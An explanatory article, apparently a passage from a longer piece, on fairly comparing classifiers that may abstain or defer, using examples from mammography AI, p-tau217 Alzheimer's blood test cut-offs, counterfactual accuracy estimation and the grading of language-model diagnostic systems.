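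Removing the easy cases also reduces reading time by less than it reduces the number of examinations. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other. The software labelled 59.4% of that group's examinations normal. If nobody read them, radiologists would save about 46% of their reading time. The true saving could be larger, because radiologists may have read these examinations quickly only because of the label, and PRAIM couldn't measure reading times without AI. But if a screening programme cut its radiologists' hours by 59% to match the drop in examinations, they would have about a quarter less time for each of the harder mammograms, at the measured speeds.

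## Comparing a classifier that may abstain with one that must answer

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models, and every error counts the same. The invented model, set to withhold an answer at scores of 20% and 60%, decides only the 800 of 1,000 patients with clear scores and is right for 95% of them. A rival model decides all 1,000 and is right for 92%. These percentages cover different groups of patients, so the higher one doesn't show that the invented model is better.

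Pietraszek explains why a classifier that may abstain and one that must answer have no obvious common measure. To say which is better, someone must first decide how many patients left without an answer count as much as one error. A hospital can either set that number or choose a comparison that doesn't need it.

### Five fair comparisons

Suppose the rival's 80 errors include 36 among the 800 patients whom the invented model decides and 44 among the other 200. The rival can also rank its answers by confidence, and its 200 least confident answers contain 30 of its errors. The table gives each model's errors, or their equivalent in cost:

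| Comparison | Invented model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair: each on the patients it decides | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Both answer for everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Both leave 200 patients undecided | 40 of 800 (5%) | 50 of 800 (6.3%) |
| Both on the invented model's 800 patients | 40 of 800 (5%) | 36 of 800 (4.5%) |
| Each undecided patient costs 0.1 of an error | 60 | 80 |
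| Clinicians see the undecided, 15% error rate | 70 | 80 |

If a clinic has nobody to follow up undecided patients, it can choose between the two models by comparing their errors when both must answer for everyone. The invented model does worse on this comparison, with 100 errors to the other's 80. The comparison doesn't measure how well a model's scores identify doubtful answers, though identifying them is the reason for having a grey zone.

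Letting both models abstain equally often suits a clinic with a fixed capacity for follow-up. Pietraszek divides the rate at which reviewers can handle cases by the rate at which cases arrive to get the largest share that can be left undecided. If 200 scans arrive each day and radiologists can review 30, the share is 15%. In the example it is 20%, or 200 patients. Leaving that many undecided removes 60 of the invented model's 100 errors but only 30 of the other model's 80, so the invented model makes fewer errors, 40 against 50. Measures such as AUGRC extend this comparison to all coverage levels. A hospital with a required error rate can instead compare how many patients each model must leave undecided to reach it.

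Scoring both models on the 800 patients the invented model answers helps to tell whether its answers are better or its patients are just easier. The rival makes four fewer errors on these patients, but that difference could easily be chance. The invented model has an advantage here because its own scores selected the patients, so a worse result for it is stronger evidence than a better one would be. The invented model's grey zone contains 44 of the rival's errors, while the rival's own least confident answers contain only 30, so the hospital could use the rival's answers with the invented model's grey zone.

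Charging for each undecided patient puts errors and abstentions on one scale. At 0.1 of an error each, the 200 undecided patients add 20 to the invented model's 40 errors. If the hospital doesn't know what to charge, it can calculate the charge at which the models tie:

break-even cost = (errors when every patient gets an answer − errors on decided patients) / undecided patients

This is (80 − 40)/200, or 0.2 errors, when compared with the rival, and (100 − 40)/200, or 0.3 errors, when compared with the invented model's own forced answers.

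Comparing whole pathways, as the mammography trials did, replaces the assumed penalty for abstaining with the errors actually made at the next step. If clinicians are wrong for 15% of the 200 undecided patients, they add 30 errors, for a total of 70. If they are wrong for 25%, the total is 90, which is more than the rival's 80. The two tie at 20%, the same break-even value of 0.2 as before, and counting the clinicians' time lowers it. A fair comparison also lets clinicians decide the rival's 200 least confident cases. If they were wrong for 15% of those, they would make 30 errors, as many as the rival made on them, so deferring those cases would not reduce errors.

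### Abstaining at random as a check

A grey zone should at least do better than leaving out the same number of patients at random. If 200 of the invented model's 1,000 patients were left out at random, about 80 of its 100 errors would remain, and its error rate would stay at about 10%. Fewer than 72 errors would rarely remain by chance. With the grey zone, only 40 remain, so the model is clearly more likely to misclassify the patients in the zone than the others.

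The same check can be applied to the Lumipulse counts. Giving all 98 indeterminate patients the same label produces 72 errors among 499 patients. Excluding 98 patients at random would reduce that to about 58 errors, while excluding the 98 indeterminate patients reduces it to 23.

A classifier's accuracy on the patients it decides fairly represents its accuracy on all patients only when it abstains at random. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) call this case unrealistic in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*.

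### The break-even cost for the Alzheimer's blood test

The FDA's table gives enough detail to calculate a break-even cost for the Lumipulse test. Half of the 98 indeterminate patients had amyloid, so labelling them all positive or all negative makes 49 errors, or 0.5 per patient. Abstaining is better when

cost of follow-up + error rate of follow-up < 0.5

with the cost measured in errors. If a brain scan is wrong for 10% of these patients, abstaining is worthwhile as long as a scan costs less than 0.4 of an error. Patients who never attend the scan, and so go untreated, don't change this limit. They fare as they would have if the laboratory had called the whole zone negative, so they reduce the advantage of abstaining without reversing it.

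The limit of 0.5 is the highest possible for a zone that would otherwise get a single label. With 98 patients, the true share with amyloid could be between about 40% and 60%. At either end, the better label would be wrong for 40% of patients, and the limit would be 0.4. The limit also falls when the disease is rarer. If only 20% of those tested had amyloid, calling the zone negative would be wrong for about 19% of its patients, so follow-up, including its own mistakes, would have to be less than 0.19 times as bad as an error.

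A single cut-off inside the zone might also make fewer than 49 errors. One that classified 60 of the 98 patients correctly would make 38 errors and lower the limit to 0.39. The FDA's table doesn't show whether such a cut-off exists.

The calculation changes again if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. The better single label is then positive, which produces 49 false alarms, or 0.5 per patient. A follow-up test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would miss about 5 people with amyloid and give about 5 false alarms. Together, these errors would be as bad as 0.25 of a false alarm per patient, so the test would be the better option if the burden of testing a patient were less than that of 0.25 of a false alarm.

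Pietraszek derives a similar limit for situations where a missed case and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. The limit applies if leaving an ill patient undecided does some fraction of the harm of a missed case, and leaving a healthy patient undecided does the same fraction of the harm of a false alarm. Abstaining can then reduce the total harm only if that fraction is no more than half.

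### One cut-off or two in patients with kidney disease

The largest direct comparison for p-tau217 is Yun, Lee and colleagues' *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 Cutoffs for Amyloid Pathology and Kidney Function* (2026). They tested 2,571 people on their main assay and compared the results with amyloid brain scans. They tried three strategies: a standard single cut-off, a single cut-off for each medical subgroup, and two cut-offs with a grey zone between them.

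Two cut-offs were more accurate than the standard single one in every subgroup, but they left 12% to 39% of patients with an intermediate result. Against a single cut-off adapted to the subgroup, the outcome depended on the condition:

| Subgroup | More accurate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | Adapted single cut-off | Adapted single cut-off cheaper |
| Anaemia | Two cut-offs, slightly | Up to 25% needed a scan, which offset the savings |
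| Obesity | Two cut-offs | Two cut-offs cheaper |

The costs included false positives, false negatives and confirmatory scans. They are a fairer basis for comparison than accuracy alone because they account for the patients whom the blood test left undecided.

Adapting the single cut-off to patients with kidney disease raised accuracy from 65% to 83%. A likely reason is that poor kidney function raises blood p-tau217 even in people without amyloid. Moving the cut-off corrects this shift for the whole group. A grey zone with unchanged limits only withholds an answer from patients whose raised levels fall inside it, and patients without amyloid whose levels exceed the upper limit still get a false positive. Knowing the patient's kidney function is therefore more useful here than being able to abstain.

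In patients with anaemia, the adapted cut-off raised accuracy less, from 80% to 86%. The confidence interval for kidney disease under the standard cut-off, 57% to 72%, implies a group of only about 150 patients. A cut-off that is optimal for a group that small may be less accurate in another, although Yun and colleagues found consistent results with a second assay in 1,578 people.

### What two cut-offs saved in a study of tau scans

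Kang, Gu and Seo (2026) compared using one cut-off with using two for a harder task, predicting from p-tau217 whether a brain scan would show tau deposits. They used two assays in 120 Koreans, 62% of whom had a positive tau scan, and four assays in 280 North Americans, 20% of whom did. Their accuracy figures for two cut-offs leave out intermediate results, so comparing them with the figures for one cut-off is unfair. Their cost estimates, which cover only people with amyloid, are based on $4,000 per confirmatory scan, $30,000 per false positive and $8,000 per missed case.

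The last column below adds a third option, a single cut-off at the upper limit of the grey zone, with everyone below it classified as negative. The figures in that column come from the study's counts. The first is exact, and the rest are upper bounds.

| Assay | Without an answer | Accuracy, one cut-off | Accuracy, two cut-offs | Cost, one cut-off | Cost, two cut-offs | Cost, upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
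| UGOT-Simoa | 20% | 84.2% | 88.5% | $356,000 | $278,000 | $318,000 |
| Lilly-MSD | 19% | 83.3% | 88.7% | $210,000 | $270,000 | $262,000 |
| Quanterix-Simoa | 39% | 74.6% | 84.2% | $1,434,000 | $864,000 | $768,000 |
| C2N ratio | 49% | 74.9% | 77.0% | $792,000 | $606,000 | $490,000 |
| Fujirebio-Lumipulse | 21% | 74.0% | 85.4% | $1,358,000 | $786,000 | $742,000 |
| Janssen-Simoa | 34% | 83.8% | 82.6% | $874,000 | $940,000 | $824,000 |

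Using two cut-offs lowered costs by 22% to 42% for four of the six assays. For three of those four, a single cut-off at the upper limit would have cost even less and required no confirmatory scans. Most of the saving came from raising the cut-off rather than from abstaining.

The original single cut-offs were a weak comparison because Kang and colleagues chose them to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity, without accounting for the costs of errors. With a false positive at $30,000 and a missed case at $8,000, the cost formula gives a rule of calling a patient positive only when the probability of tau is above 79%. With the Fujirebio assay, 40 of the 53 people with a positive tau scan had a firm blood result, so only 13 of the 56 people in the grey zone had tau. Calling all 56 negative would have given an accuracy of 83.6% in all 269 people, compared with 85.4% in the 213 with a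 firm result. It would also have missed 19 people with tau, compared with 6 for the original cut-off, so it is better only if missed cases really cost that little.

The break-even rule explains the pattern. A scan costs half as much as a missed case, so scanning everyone in the grey zone is cheaper than calling them all negative only if more than half of them have tau. With UGOT-Simoa, 17 of 24 did and abstaining saved money, but fewer than half did with each of the other five assays.

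For Lilly-MSD, the upper limit of the grey zone was below the original single cut-off, so using two cut-offs produced more false positives and more scans than using one. For Janssen-Simoa, accuracy fell even though a third of the results were excluded, but the paper's discussion describes it as improved.

Kang and colleagues call their prices illustrative because no drug against tau is on the market yet. They took the $30,000 from the price of an amyloid-lowering drug and the $8,000 from its estimated health benefit. At those prices, treating a patient correctly would cost more than the benefit is worth, but they leave this out of their comparison. More accurate prices could change the ranking of strategies, but any new comparison would need a single cut-off chosen for the same prices.

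### Weighting errors instead of leaving patients out

Researchers can also recognize that some cases are borderline without excluding any. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each error a weight that depends on how clear-cut the case was:

weighted error = total weight of wrong answers / total weight of all cases

In one test, a model used age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index to predict whether a person's systolic blood pressure was above 130. Each error was weighted by how far the measured pressure was from 130, so misclassifying someone at 170 counted 40 times as much as misclassifying someone at 131. The model was wrong for 21.7% of people, but its weighted error was 14.8%. In another test, on online comments that several people had rated for toxicity, errors were weighted by how much the raters agreed. The unweighted error was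 5.3% and the weighted error was 1.8%, because most of the mistakes were on comments that the raters also disagreed about.

Weighting errors this way lets us compare two classifiers on all patients without heavily penalizing either for errors on near coin-tosses. But the weight has to depend on the patient's true condition, not on the classifier's score. Blood pressures of 129 and 131 mean nearly the same thing for health, so confusing them matters little. An error on a Lumipulse ratio in the middle of the grey zone may matter much more, because half of the patients there have amyloid and missing it may be as serious for them as for anyone else.

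### Estimating the answers a classifier withheld

Some of these comparisons depend on how the abstaining classifier would have performed on the patients it left undecided. If a laboratory reports the score, anyone can find this out by applying a single cut-off. Commercial software may instead return only a message to refer the patient, and its maker may not reveal the underlying answer.

Choe and colleagues treat these hidden answers as missing data. They estimate a classifier's counterfactual score, which is how well it would have done if it had to answer every case. In one of their examples, a hospital compares two radiology products that send undecided scans to a radiologist. When the radiologist is also unsure, the hospital may want the software's answer.

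One can estimate how accurate an abstaining classifier would be if it answered every case by giving more weight to its answers on the kinds of case it rarely decides. Suppose software reads 100 scans. It answers all 50 easy ones and gets them all right. It answers only 10 of the 50 hard ones, chosen at random, and gets 8 right. Its accuracy on the scans it decided is 58/60, or 97%. But each hard scan it answered stands for five hard scans, so it would probably have been right on 40 of the 50. Its estimated accuracy on all 100 scans is therefore 90%.

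Real patients don't fall into two neat groups, so the full method estimates two things from each patient's data: *m*, the chance that an answer would be right, and *q*, the chance that the classifier gives one. Each patient then contributes

*m* + (*a* / *q*) × (*s* − *m*)

where *a* is 1 if the classifier answered and 0 if it abstained, and *s* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average over all patients is the estimate. The second part corrects *m* wherever a real answer is available. The bias depends on the errors in *m* and *q* multiplied together, so it is small if either estimate is nearly right.

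In a simulation with 2,000 cases, two classifiers were right on 86% and 81% of the cases they decided. If both had answered every case, they would have been right on 86% and 74%, so accuracy on decided cases understated the difference by more than half. With flexible models for *m* and *q*, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference 95% of the time, while intervals based on *m* alone missed it in at least 64% of runs.

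The estimate assumes that the classifier did not see the test patients during training and that every kind of patient has some chance of getting an answer. A hospital can ensure the first by using its own records. An ordinary grey zone breaks the second, because patients whose scores lie between the limits never get an answer. The decided cases would then look the same whether the withheld answers were all right or all wrong.

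Choe and colleagues got a correct result with fixed thresholds in one experiment on photographs. They explain that the two classifiers happened to abstain on similar images and would have done about equally well on them. A hospital couldn't assume that the classifiers it compares would be similar in these ways.

The proposed remedy is to require vendors to reveal, for an agreed share of abstentions, the answer the classifier would have given. If a vendor revealed 200 answers chosen at random from 2,000 abstentions and 30% were wrong, the hospital would know the error rate for all 2,000 to within about 6 percentage points. Only the evaluators would need to see these answers, so the rule need not affect any patient's care.

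### Do unused answers matter?

One objection to scoring withheld answers is that they harm nobody. If a good specialist sees every patient whose case the software leaves undecided, it doesn't matter whether the software would have been right. Giving credit for withheld answers could even favour a product that abstains needlessly.

By contrast, an earlier measure by Condessa and colleagues, which Choe and colleagues discuss, counts an abstention as a success if the hidden answer would have been wrong. The two measures can rank the same products in opposite orders. For example, the software with 100 scans might have a competitor that abstains equally often but would be right on only 60% of the hard scans. The first product has the better counterfactual score, 90% to 80%. The competitor is no better on any scan, but it has the better score on Condessa's measure, 72% to 66%, because more of its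 abstentions prevented an error.

When a hospital has a reliable next step, the objection is right and the pathway comparison is the one to use. Hidden answers matter when the next step can fail, such as when no radiologist is on duty. They also matter for deciding whether to abstain at all, because the break-even cost depends on how many of the forced answers for undecided patients would have been wrong. Calculating that cost requires knowing or estimating those answers.

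### Measuring what deferral changed

When a clinician takes over the undecided cases, a hospital may also want to know how much the handover itself improved accuracy. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask what would have happened to the same patient if the case had not been deferred.

If the model's answer is on record for every deferred patient, the effect of deferring each one can be scored as +1 if only the clinician was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier hypothetical example, the model would have been wrong for 60 of the 200 deferred patients, and the clinicians were wrong for 30. Deferral therefore raised accuracy by 15 percentage points among deferred patients and by 3 points among all 1,000.

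Often either the model's answer or the clinician's is missing. The model may not show its answer for deferred patients, or a hospital may have handed some of its clinicians' cases to the model and no longer know what the clinicians would have said. In such cases, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just on either side of the threshold for deferral. Suppose the model defers patients whose deferral score is 0.50 or more. Patients at 0.49 and 0.51 should be almost equally difficult to classify, but the model answers for the first group and a clinician for the second. If the model is right for 78% of the first group and the clinician for 85% of the second, deferral improves accuracy by about 7 percentage points at the threshold.

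This estimate applies only near the threshold. It doesn't measure how well clinicians do on the hardest cases, far above the threshold, or how they would have done on the easy ones. But it helps in deciding whether to move the threshold. A gain of 7 points means that deferring slightly more patients would prevent about 7 errors for every 100 additional patients deferred, which the hospital can weigh against the clinicians' time. If the effect is negative, the system already defers too many patients.

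The method assumes that accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold if the same decision-maker handled cases on both sides. The estimated effect of deferral also includes the effect of anything else that changes at the threshold. If deferred patients get an extra scan as well as a clinician, the 7 points include the benefit of the scan. The method also assumes that one patient's deferral doesn't affect another's result, which may be false when a long queue leaves clinicians less time for each case.

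Hospitals that can afford it could avoid most of these difficulties by having clinicians also read a random sample of the cases that the software decides. The Córdoba mammography trial went further and gave every woman both kinds of reading.

### Grading language models that may decline to answer

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of not knowing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, and an abstention earns nothing. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that such grading rewards models for guessing. Taking away points for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses *w* points, answering pays only when

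chance of being right > *w* / (1 + *w*)

Chow's rule, applied to an exam, sets the limit at 50% when the penalty is one point and at 75% when it is three points.

In *MOBAYES*, Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) tested MediQ, a system that uses a language model to question patients before diagnosing them, on 100 simulated patients based on US medical exam questions. When MediQ could abstain, it diagnosed 44 patients and was right about 37 of them (84%). When it had to diagnose everyone, it was right about 56, but wrong diagnoses rose from 7 to 44. If a correct diagnosis earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, forced answers score higher, by 56 points to 37. If each wrong diagnosis loses a point, abstaining scores higher, by 30 points to 12. The two tie when a wrong diagnosis loses about half a point.

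Kesmen and colleagues rank systems mainly by the harmonic mean of coverage and accuracy on decided cases. Forced answers also score higher on this measure here, by 72 to 58. The measure has a serious weakness in medicine, because a system that answers for 60 of 100 patients and is right for 90% of them scores the same as one that answers for 90 and is right for 60% of them. Both give 54 right diagnoses, but the first gives 6 wrong ones and the second gives 36.

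They also compared systems at matched coverage, meaning that each system answered the same share of cases. In their own system, the language model only talks to the patient, while a separate statistical module calculates the probability of each disease and abstains if none reaches a threshold. Adjusting this threshold can give the system any coverage. A language model working alone determines when to abstain without an adjustable threshold. Its coverage is therefore fixed, so a fair comparison sets their system to the same coverage.

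Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model since superseded, answered for 96% of 50 simulated patients when used alone and was right for 62.5% of those. At the same coverage, the best version of the new system was right for 81%, or 39 patients rather than 30. But the version that used Llama-4-Scout was right for only 58% at that coverage, according to the tables in the paper by Kesmen and colleagues. Their statement that every version beat every standalone model at every matched coverage is therefore incorrect.

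Matching coverage removes the advantage of choosing easier patients, but not the new system's advantage in information. The system's statistical module had learned how diseases and symptoms go together from about a million training records in the same synthetic collection that supplied the test patients. In a further test with 18 diseases, the module instead got its statistics from GPT-5.4. The system then decided 90% of patients and was right for 78% of those, while GPT-5.4 alone decided 86% and was right for 81% of those. With 50 patients in each test, this difference is too small to detect.
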